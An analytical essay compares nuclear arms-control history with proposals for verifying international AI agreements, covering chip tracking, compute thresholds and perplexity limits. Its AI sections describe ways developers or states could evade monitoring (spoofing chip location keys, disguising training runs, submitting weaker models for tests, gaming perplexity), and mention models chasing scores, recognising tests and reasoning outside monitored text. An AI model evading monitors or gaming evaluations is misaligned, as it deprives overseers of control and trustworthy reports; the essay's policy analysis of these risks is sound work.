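Treaties directly account for at most about a sixth of the fall in the American nuclear stockpile since 1967. Most of the rest came from presidents' unilateral decisions and the retirement of old weapons. The case that treaties caused cuts is stronger for deployed strategic weapons, which START I and New START limited. The table compares the main agreements and initiatives.

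| | What it covered | Verification | Who gained more | Size of the cut | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and II, 1972–79 | launchers | satellites | roughly even | no warheads | US dropped the limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | inspections, portal monitoring | US in numbers, Soviet Union in warning time | 2,692 missiles | US withdrew in 2019 |
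| START I, 1991 | deployed strategic weapons | inspections, data exchange | mostly US | 45% of accountable warheads | expired in 2009 |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | mainly tactical weapons | none | both shed unwanted weapons | perhaps 17,000 weapons | Russia still keeps some of its pledges |
| Return of inherited weapons, 1992–96 | strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus | Ukrainian observers | US and Russia | about 3,000 warheads | complete in 1996 |
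| Uranium purchase, 1993 | surplus weapons uranium | monitors on pipes | both | 500 tonnes | complete in 2013 |
| START II, 1993 | strategic warheads, MIRVed ICBMs | START I's, with additions | US | none | never in force |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | deployed strategic warheads | none of its own | US | little beyond existing plans | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | deployed strategic weapons | inspections, data exchange | Russia in numbers, US in information | 16% of deployed warheads by 2018 | expired in 2026 |

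### The timing of the American cuts

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's figures for the end of each fiscal year, the U.S. stockpile fell by 27,507 warheads between 1967 and 2023, as follows.

| Fiscal years | Treaties and initiatives | Fall in warheads | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1988 | no treaty required cuts until June 1988 | 8,050 | 29% |
| 1988–1991 | INF Treaty carried out | 4,197 | 15% |
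| 1991–1994 | presidential initiatives; START I not yet in force | 8,029 | 29% |
| 1994–2001 | START I carried out | 453 | 2% |
| 2001–2010 | Moscow Treaty | 5,460 | 20% |
| 2010–2018 | New START carried out | 1,281 | 5% |
| 2018–2023 | New START limits fully in force | 37 | 0.1% |

Only 6 percent of the decline came in the years when the United States was carrying out START I and New START. This figure understates the effect of START I, because the United States began cutting before the treaty took effect. It is also a poor guide to how the treaties affected deployed forces.

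No treaty required the warhead cuts made under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the decline under Nixon to the retirement of large numbers of older warheads, which outweighed the multiple warheads (MIRVs) the military was putting on its missiles. Ford then removed 1,956 warheads, and Carter removed 1,810.

The largest one-year fall in the US stockpile was 5,300 warheads in fiscal 1992, more than two years before START I took effect. Much of it came from the tactical weapons that George H. W. Bush had given up in September 1991. The next big cut came under his son, George W. Bush, who decided in June 2004 to reduce the stockpile by nearly 50 percent by 2012, according to Kristensen's *White House Announces (Secret) Nuclear Weapons Cuts*. He later moved the deadline up to 2007. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the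 treaties since the Cold War reduced only deployed strategic weapons and left the overall stockpile to the president's discretion.

These figures allow a rough upper limit on what the treaties did directly:

- The INF Treaty covered 846 American missiles, each with one warhead.
- The stockpile fell by 8,482 warheads between 1991 and 2001. By Handler's estimates, unilateral cuts in tactical weapons account for 5,495 of them. That leaves 2,987, presumably strategic, which START I might explain.
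- The stockpile fell by 1,281 warheads while the United States was carrying out New START. But 553 of them went in one unilateral cut, as Kristensen, in *Obama Administration Announces Unilateral Nuclear Weapon Cuts*, reports. That leaves 728.

The total is 4,561 warheads, or 17 percent of the decline. This is an upper limit on the treaties' direct effect, because Norris and Cochran found that most of the strategic weapons due to go under START I were old, and nobody can separate the treaty's cuts from retirements that were already planned. The limit is approximate, since Handler's estimates and the official series may not count exactly the same warheads. It also leaves out indirect effects. For example, Bush might have kept more tactical weapons if he had not signed START I eight weeks earlier.

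A similar calculation for Russia is impossible without official figures. Outside estimates put the Soviet total at about 37,000 warheads in 1990 and Russia's at 27,000 in 1995, so most of this large early fall also came before START I took effect. But series such as Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* rely on independent analysts' work.

### Five explanations

The end of the Cold War explains more of the decline than any other cause. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, and the cuts included weapons that no treaty covered. But more than a quarter of the American decline happened during the Cold War. Good relations made cuts possible but did not determine their timing, since the stockpile fell by only about 500 warheads between 1994 and 2002, when relations with Russia were much better than in the 1980s.

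Economic collapse explains much of the decline in Russia's strategic forces. Russian supporters of START II had expected about 1,500 warheads by 2010 with or without that treaty. The treaty never took effect, and Russia declared 1,537 in February 2011. But START I was in force for most of that time and the United States was also cutting, so the accurate prediction does not show how far Russia's forces would have fallen from economic collapse alone. The collapse also slowed some of the reductions, because Russia needed American money to destroy missiles. And it does not explain why the United States, whose economy did not collapse, reduced its stockpile by 74 percent between 1989 and 2007.

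Many of the weapons had also lost their purpose. This fits the retirements of the 1970s, the cuts to nuclear artillery that could no longer reach Soviet troops, and George W. Bush's cuts. It fits the cuts to the SS-18 less well, because Russian opponents of START II still valued the force that START I halved.

Supporters of arms control argue that treaties made it safe to cut arsenals. Knox (2026) writes in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that the treaties allowed the two countries to pursue enormous cuts to their stockpiles. The case of the SS-18 and the restraint both sides showed after Russia suspended New START support this view. But bargaining over treaties can also delay cuts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Obama made further cuts conditional on Russia's agreement, and Putin refused. As a result, the United States kept a third more deployed warheads than it thought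 it needed.

Treaties can lead to more spending on weapons. The Senate approved New START only after Obama promised to modernise the remaining arsenal. In *No Losers*, Perkovich describes such promises as a regular condition of ratification in the United States. He quotes Senator Stuart Symington, who complained in 1972 that officials were using the SALT talks "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures".

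Public and scientific pressure is the hardest of the five to measure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* identifies two major waves of anti-nuclear protest, in the 1950s and the 1980s, and notes that Reagan and Gorbachev were receptive to the second. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to propose the zero option in 1981 partly because the administration had to appear interested in arms control to get money for new weapons. Gorbachev surprised Washington by accepting it six years later. Pressure may therefore have produced an offer that its sponsors did not expect to carry out. But the deepest American cuts, in 1992 and between 2003 and 2007, came after the protests of the 1980s.

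### Upheaval as an opening for agreement

The five explanations concern why governments wanted fewer weapons. Vaynman (2026) argues that rivals turn that interest into a formal agreement when there is domestic political volatility, meaning changes such as a new leader or public unrest that might alter a state's foreign policy. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states.

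Upheaval makes a rival harder to read. Vaynman defines uncertainty as greatest when a government sees a 50 percent chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat. At 10 or 90 percent, the government is fairly sure what it faces. An increase in uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways:

- **Hedging.** Two states that trusted each other to show restraint become less sure. They replace an informal understanding with a formal agreement and light monitoring.
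- **Risking.** A state that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and accepts a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that having no deal is worth 0, while informal restraint is worth 10 if the rival complies and −15 if it cheats. Light monitoring changes these values to 9 and −10. Intrusive monitoring changes them to 5 and −3, because it exposes more secrets but catches cheating sooner. The table gives the average value of each choice.

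| Chance that the rival complies | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 | informal restraint |
| 70% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | light monitoring |
| 40% | −5.0 | −2.4 | 0.2 | intrusive monitoring |
| 10% | −12.5 | −8.1 | −2.2 | no deal |

A government that raises its estimate of the chance that its rival will comply from 10 to 40 percent still expects the rival to cheat, but it now has a reason to sign.

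In her 2014 dissertation, Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and unrest both made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes, and their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as she had predicted. Governments change so often that almost any treaty can be linked to a new leader, so a few well-chosen cases would prove little.

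The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. The Moscow Treaty looks more like hedging, since two governments on fairly good terms wrote down a promise that would outlast both presidents and added no inspections. The presidential initiatives are harder to fit into her theory. They followed a coup attempt, yet the two governments neither signed anything nor monitored the tactical weapons. Vaynman studies only written agreements, so her theory does not cover the exchange that removed the most warheads. Upheaval can also block a deal. It helped Bush and Yeltsin reach START II, but fights between Yeltsin and the Duma then held up ratification for years.

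Vaynman assumes that rivals can gain from arms control and asks when they agree to it. Her results therefore help explain why the treaties exist, but not how many warheads they removed.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought that arms control could never work. In *House of Cards* (1992) he described an "arms control paradox": the more two states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. He concluded that agreements are impossible between real enemies and unimportant between states that get along.

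Two writers at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, have revived the argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, notes that the United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France, and argues that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and will not accept limits that get in their way. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies Gray's view to a century of cases. Soviet strategic weapons grew about fourfold between 1972 and 1985, despite SALT. The INF Treaty and the presidential initiatives became possible only when relations improved under Gorbachev, and Russia stopped observing them when relations worsened. Dodge adds that democracies keep their agreements while authoritarian rivals break them, and that the United States can seldom bring a violator back into compliance.

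The order of events supports much of this. SALT did not stop the growth in warheads, and hostility returned before New START ended. However, some of Dodge's evidence is wrong or incomplete. She writes that Russia did not reciprocate the presidential initiatives, but the US government accepted in 2020 that Russia had probably made the stockpile cuts it declared. Perkovich notes that the Soviet Union corrected one violation of the ABM Treaty, a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the United States later left the treaty while Russia was complying with it.

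Perkovich's main reply is that political relations and arms control reinforce each other, so seeking restraint can itself improve relations. He cites a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries were about to spend colossal sums without becoming safer. The letter began the process that led to SALT and the ABM Treaty. This example shows that enemies can share an interest in avoiding waste, but it doesn't show that the talks made them less hostile.

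Vaynman's theory suggests that Gray's paradox leaves out governments that do not know how hostile their rival is. Reagan's advisers were in that position in 1987, so the INF Treaty was neither impossible nor obviously unnecessary. A treaty can also outlast the good relations that produced it. New START was signed when relations were better, and American officials found no large Russian breach of its limits in 2024, two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine. Gray's claim is hard to test, because a sceptic can treat any successful treaty as proof that relations were already good enough to make it unnecessary.

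### Which explanation fits each case

No single explanation covers all the successes and failures.

| Case | What explains it best | What fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| US decline, 1967–88 | retirement of old weapons | end of hostility |
| INF Treaty | upheaval in Moscow, after American deployments | Gray's paradox |
| START I | easing hostility, with inspections that made cuts safer | obsolescence alone, because of the SS-18 |
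| Presidential initiatives | obsolete weapons and fear of losing control of them | need for monitoring |
| Failure of START II | disputes over NATO and missile defence | Russian poverty, which favoured acceptance |
| US cuts, 2003–07 | surplus weapons | treaty requirements |
| New START | value of limits and information to both sides | Russian poverty, since the US made most of the cuts |
| End of limits, 2023–26 | renewed hostility | upheaval, despite three changes of US president since 2017 |

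The INF Treaty, the first to be inspected, came within a few years of Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet economic crisis, so nobody can say how far relations would have improved without the treaty. It is also unclear whether Russia would have rebuilt its forces or let them shrink if the United States had kept more than 8,000 strategic warheads.

It is easier to investigate whether the treaties kept forces down after the cuts, because neither country has had legal limits on its forces since 5 February 2026. If their deployed forces stay near 1,550 warheads for many years, the limits were probably not what kept them there. A rapid increase would suggest that the limits mattered, although the growth of China's arsenal could also cause one. No increase has been visible in the ten months since the limits ended, but that is too short a time to tell.

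## What could be counted and inspected in AI

Nuclear treaties limited missiles, silos and bombers largely because each side could count the other's, although the warheads would do the damage. The nearest thing to a warhead in AI is a trained model, which consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with access to the file can copy it and hide the copy on ordinary storage drives. But training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so most proposals involve counting the chips and inspecting the data centres that house them.

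### Chips as the thing to count

Advanced AI chips are physical and expensive, and only a few firms make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A government may be able to hide a data centre, or train a model across several small ones, but the chips would still come from those few firms. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, from declarations or by monitoring the factories, and then make sure that none left without being recorded.

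Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a 2023 case study by Mauricio Baker, was an early attempt to apply nuclear verification to AI treaties. Several proposals that Hatz describes treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Chips are more like enriched uranium than like missiles, because both chips and enriched uranium have civilian uses and come from a small number of plants. But uranium in a warhead is unavailable for other uses, while a chip that has finished training one model can train another. A limit on training would leave existing models in place, just as a ban on making plutonium would leave existing warheads.

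Chips are also only one ingredient in AI, and counting them cannot show that somebody has found a better way to use them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and some advances come from small laboratories.

### What a compute threshold would catch

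Suppose an agreement bans any training run of 10^26 operations or more, where an operation is a single calculation by a chip. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second spends part of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40 percent of that speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips a developer needs is:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 28,900

Inspectors would easily notice so many chips in one place. The next table shows how the developer could make the run smaller, slower or more spread out.

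| Change | Operations | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 28,900 for 100 days |
| Run lasts 300 days | 10^26 | 9,600 |
| Six sites share the work | 10^26 | 4,800 at each site |
| Chips are ten times faster | 10^26 | 2,900 |
| Better algorithms need a tenth of the operations | 10^25 | 2,900 |

The first three changes make the run harder to find, but the run still breaks the rule. Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because the developer can get an equally good model without breaking the rule. The launcher limits of the 1970s had a similar weakness, since both sides put more warheads on the missiles they were allowed.

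Better algorithms have already weakened the 10^26 threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some at the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the recommendation is not obviously self-serving. On the assumptions above, a 10^25 threshold would require inspectors to watch for groups of 2,900 chips, and it would need to fall again as algorithms improved.

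### Finding the chips and checking their work

Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. They also describe a way to locate chips from a distance, in which servers around the world would send coded messages to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only a rough location, without foreigners entering the building. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could send the replies from another machine.

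A chip's location does not show what it is doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The data centre keeps a register of every job its chips perform.
2. The verifiers check the register, for instance by re-running parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust.
3. They subtract the confirmed chip-hours from the total. The remainder has to be too small for a banned training run.

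A data centre running 100,000 of the chips described above all year would perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would take up about 8 percent of the chips' time, so verifiers would have to account for more than 92 percent of that time to rule out an undeclared run of that size. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, they would have to account for more than 99 percent.

The second step brings back the information barrier problem, since the host has to let a machine examine secret code and data without letting the inspectors see them. Scher and Thiergart describe a computing centre that both sides trust as "a tall order". Power meters are less intrusive, because they show how hard the chips are working without revealing the code. But a government could try to disguise a banned run as ordinary work.

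Another option is to make large training runs impractical. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. For example, a set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes and would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second. The same connection could carry well over 100,000 words of text a second, so the chips could still answer users' questions. This limit too would weaken if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

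### Six layers of verification

Mauricio Baker later led a team that combined such measures into a single scheme. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared uses of large numbers of chips obey the rules, and they have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. The scheme has six layers:

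- Security features inside the chips log traces of what the chips do, for confidential analysis.
- Network taps intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters estimate the total amount of computing, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes protect and reward employees who report violations.
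- Inspectors interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies collect evidence of their own.

Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Even weak layers would be more likely to catch a violation together than alone if they worked independently. If each had a 20 percent chance of exposing a violation (an invented figure), the three that rely on people would together have a 49 percent chance, and all six would have a 74 percent chance. In the earlier numerical example with d = 0.9, a 49 percent chance would deter only ordinary cheating, while a 74 percent chance would also deter cheating that allowed a breakout. The layers would not be fully independent, however, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programmes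 and the interviews.

Most of these measures have a nuclear counterpart. The last column of the table below is based on judgements in Scher and Thiergart (2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025).

| Measure for AI | Nuclear counterpart | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | data exchange | available, but has to include chips already in use |
| Visits to data centres | on-site inspection | available |
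| Monitoring of chip factories | portal monitoring | available, given access |
| Location reports from chips | serial numbers in New START's database | needs chips that resist tampering |
| Re-running samples of work | information barrier | trusted computers still to be built |
| Network taps and power sensors | monitors on uranium pipes | suitable devices and methods of analysis still needed |
| Intelligence agencies | national technical means | available, effectiveness unclear |
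| Whistleblowers and interviews | no close counterpart in the treaties | available, effectiveness unclear |

The measures that are ready need a great deal of access or depend on people talking, and most of those that would protect secrets are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers would need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside each AI chip and check its work. But Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that, unless substantial further research was done, a determined government could get around the technical layers of verification.

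Some agreements might require tests of the models themselves, for example to find out whether they make biological weapons easier to build. The host could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses, much as a country could present a fake warhead for dismantlement. Confidential Computing, a feature of some Nvidia chips, partly addresses this problem. It can run a test that both sides have approved while hiding the model from the tester, and it could also help confirm that the tested weights are the ones in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from tampering with these checks.

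It is also difficult to know what to test for. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could check. Researchers have no comparable measurement that shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a developer obeyed a rule from whether the rule reduces the danger.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

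Almost every technology that armed forces use also has civilian uses, but some have been much easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which depends on how the two look, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly states can convert one into the other. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspectors examining a widely used technology will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

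Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way and examined the attempts to limit them. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | long-range missiles: fewest obstacles to agreement | warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

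They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", because agreements there need intrusive inspections that would reveal more than governments can accept. By these criteria, AI belongs there. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or a military planning system, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. An inspector at a large data centre could also get close to company secrets, customers' files and government work.

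An agreement could avoid part of this problem by limiting all training runs above a certain size, because inspectors would not need to know whether a run is military. That would make AI more like nuclear technology, where states have accepted intensive inspections, but it would also restrict civilian work. Baker and colleagues limit this burden by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspections could still expose secrets, and most of the unfinished devices in their scheme are needed because of that risk. They add that the monitoring system could concentrate information and power, so they recommend that several parties approve any step to enforce the rules.

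The pattern among the 24 technologies is evidence of an obstacle to an AI agreement, but it does not prove that one is impossible. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome. Governments may also have failed to limit drones and cyber weapons because they valued these weapons too much, and better inspection would not have changed that.

### Perplexity as a counting rule

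Governments could limit what models can do rather than the computing that goes into them, but they would then need a counting rule. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss because it comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

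Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures as a first step. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal did not include a first limit or a date. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI endorsed perplexity as a basis for shared standards, alongside other evaluations.

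Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity captures the improvement when a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same number of operations. But perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an internal Anthropic index.

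| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki himself as acknowledging that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Losses have fallen again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may track recent progress better than it did in those years.

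START I's discount for bombers left a similar gap, but it steered both sides towards slower weapons. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reward-based training, which he considers riskier because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's recent tests, the models with more pretraining scored better on automated measures of misbehaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest (lower is better). Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret. He also accepts part of OpenAI's case, because models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning that never appears in the text people monitor.

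Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities the developer hid. START I's minimum warhead count for new missiles guarded against a similar trick.

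Comparing companies is a more manageable problem. They use different test texts and divide text into different units, so their published scores are not comparable, but Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare one set of texts for everyone. They are more worried about breakout. Developers could keep improving their algorithms while observing the limit, and a company that left the agreement could then use these unused methods to catch up very quickly. Stored warheads created the same risk under New START. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because even a temporary delay would provide more time, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

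Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. START I similarly combined limits on launchers, warheads and throw-weight, which made it harder to exploit a gap in any one of them. Inspectors could check most of those limits by counting or measuring hardware, but Kaplan's measures would require access to unreleased models and internal research, which are among the things AI companies most want to protect.

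## Whether rival AI developers would accept limits

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit how powerful their systems become. Better inspections would make cheating harder to hide, but they would not be enough to bring about such limits, because a government that expects to win an unrestricted competition has little reason to sign an agreement.

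### Which game the rivals are in

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of a future arms race deters cheating. AI competition may work differently if one side can win permanently. For example, AI systems might become able to build better AI systems, so a lead of a few months would keep growing. The winner would then have little to fear from an agreement ending.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 3 per period, as in the earlier example, which comes to 30 in total at d = 0.9. Winning the race is worth 5 in every period, or 50 in total, and losing is worth nothing. A side that secretly breaks the agreement wins unless its rival finds out in time, which happens with probability q. Both sides then race openly. Any race, secret or open, carries a risk r of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, such as losing control of an AI system.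 If a side has a chance w of winning the open race, it will comply when:

q ≥ [50(1 − r) − 30] ÷ [50(1 − r)(1 − w)]

| Risk of disaster (r) | Lowest q if the side has an even chance of winning | Lowest q if it expects to win 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | no deal possible |
| 10% | 0.67 | no deal possible |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

If there is no risk of disaster, inspectors have to catch four in five attempts to cheat, compared with one in nine in the earlier example. A side that expects to win 70 percent of the time will refuse any deal unless it thinks the risk of disaster is above one in seven. If the risk is above 40 percent, even certain victory is worth less than joint restraint, so the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it is confident the other will too. Two governments can both expect to win 70 percent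 of the time, though at least one must be wrong, and neither will sign if both think the risk of disaster is below one in seven.

The best evidence on which game fits would be how long leads last. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Toby Ord's history of the atomic bomb project, summarised by Hatz, also suggests that leads are short. Soviet spies got past the wartime secrecy at Los Alamos, and Ord expects key AI ideas to leak even under similar security. But a short lead could become a lasting one if AI could improve itself without human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace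 human control, calls for global action*.

Another test would be to offer a rival government an equal limit with inspections. It would probably accept if it feared only that the other side would cheat, try to weaken the inspections if it was tempted to cheat itself, and refuse the limit, however good the inspections, if it expected to win the race.

Officials' public statements are weaker evidence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in the AI talks, has said that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). He seems to be describing a race that one country can win, but an official who would accept a limit might say the same thing to get better terms.

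### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed cover the early years of nuclear technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most scholars in the review do not see AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Critics of the nuclear comparison add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private groups develop much of it, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its dangers.

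Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, gives examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but weaker reasons to copy nuclear institutions. Many of the works Hatz reviewed discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of those stress the limitations of that approach. Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who find the comparison helpful.

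The Baruch Plan, one of the failed proposals in these studies, would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could see a freeze on AI at present levels in much the same way.

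### Five conditions that helped nuclear cuts

The table compares the conditions behind the nuclear reductions with those in AI.

| Condition | Nuclear cuts around 1991 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | each side counted more than 10,000 strategic warheads | partly met: the US leads, China is close |
| Mutual vulnerability | each could destroy the other | partly met: both are exposed to accidents and cyberattacks |
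| Surplus weapons with little civilian value | thousands of obsolete weapons | not met |
| Two parties | two governments that owned the weapons | two leading governments, but many private developers |
| Political thaw | the Cold War was ending | limited |

The largest difference from nuclear arms control is that AI developers lack a surplus. Bush could give up obsolete weapons, but an AI company can sell the use of almost any chip it doesn't need for training. A limit on AI would therefore reduce both sides' income and useful research as well as their military power. Governments may find it easier to ban uses that neither side wants, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear missile.

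Parity helps negotiators because both sides can accept the same limit. But it may also make the competition more dangerous, as it does in a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes. In that model, spending on safety can even raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Privately owned AI developers also compete with others in their own country. A company that slows down may lose customers to a domestic rival before any foreign one catches up. Governments can remedy this by passing laws that bind all their own companies at once.

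Some companies say they want such rules. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation with independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. OpenAI's support for shared limits based partly on perplexity also suggests that some developers would hold back if others did. But leading companies also have a commercial interest in rules that slow everyone, since these could protect their lead.

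The political thaw between the United States and China is real but narrow. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The two countries' militaries held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These talks are meant to keep a continuing rivalry from turning into war by accident. The nuclear cuts of 1991 followed the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe, a much larger change than this thaw.

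The pace of change in AI is another obstacle. START I took nine years from proposal to signature. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that AI may change considerably during negotiations. An agreement would therefore need a standing body to revise its limits. If that body needed both sides' consent, as the START I commission did, the side that gained from an outdated limit could block a revision.

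### Waiting for a shared sense of danger

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. According to Hatz, they conclude that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI means and how restraint would benefit them. In the numerical example, this would mean that both governments had come to believe that r is high.

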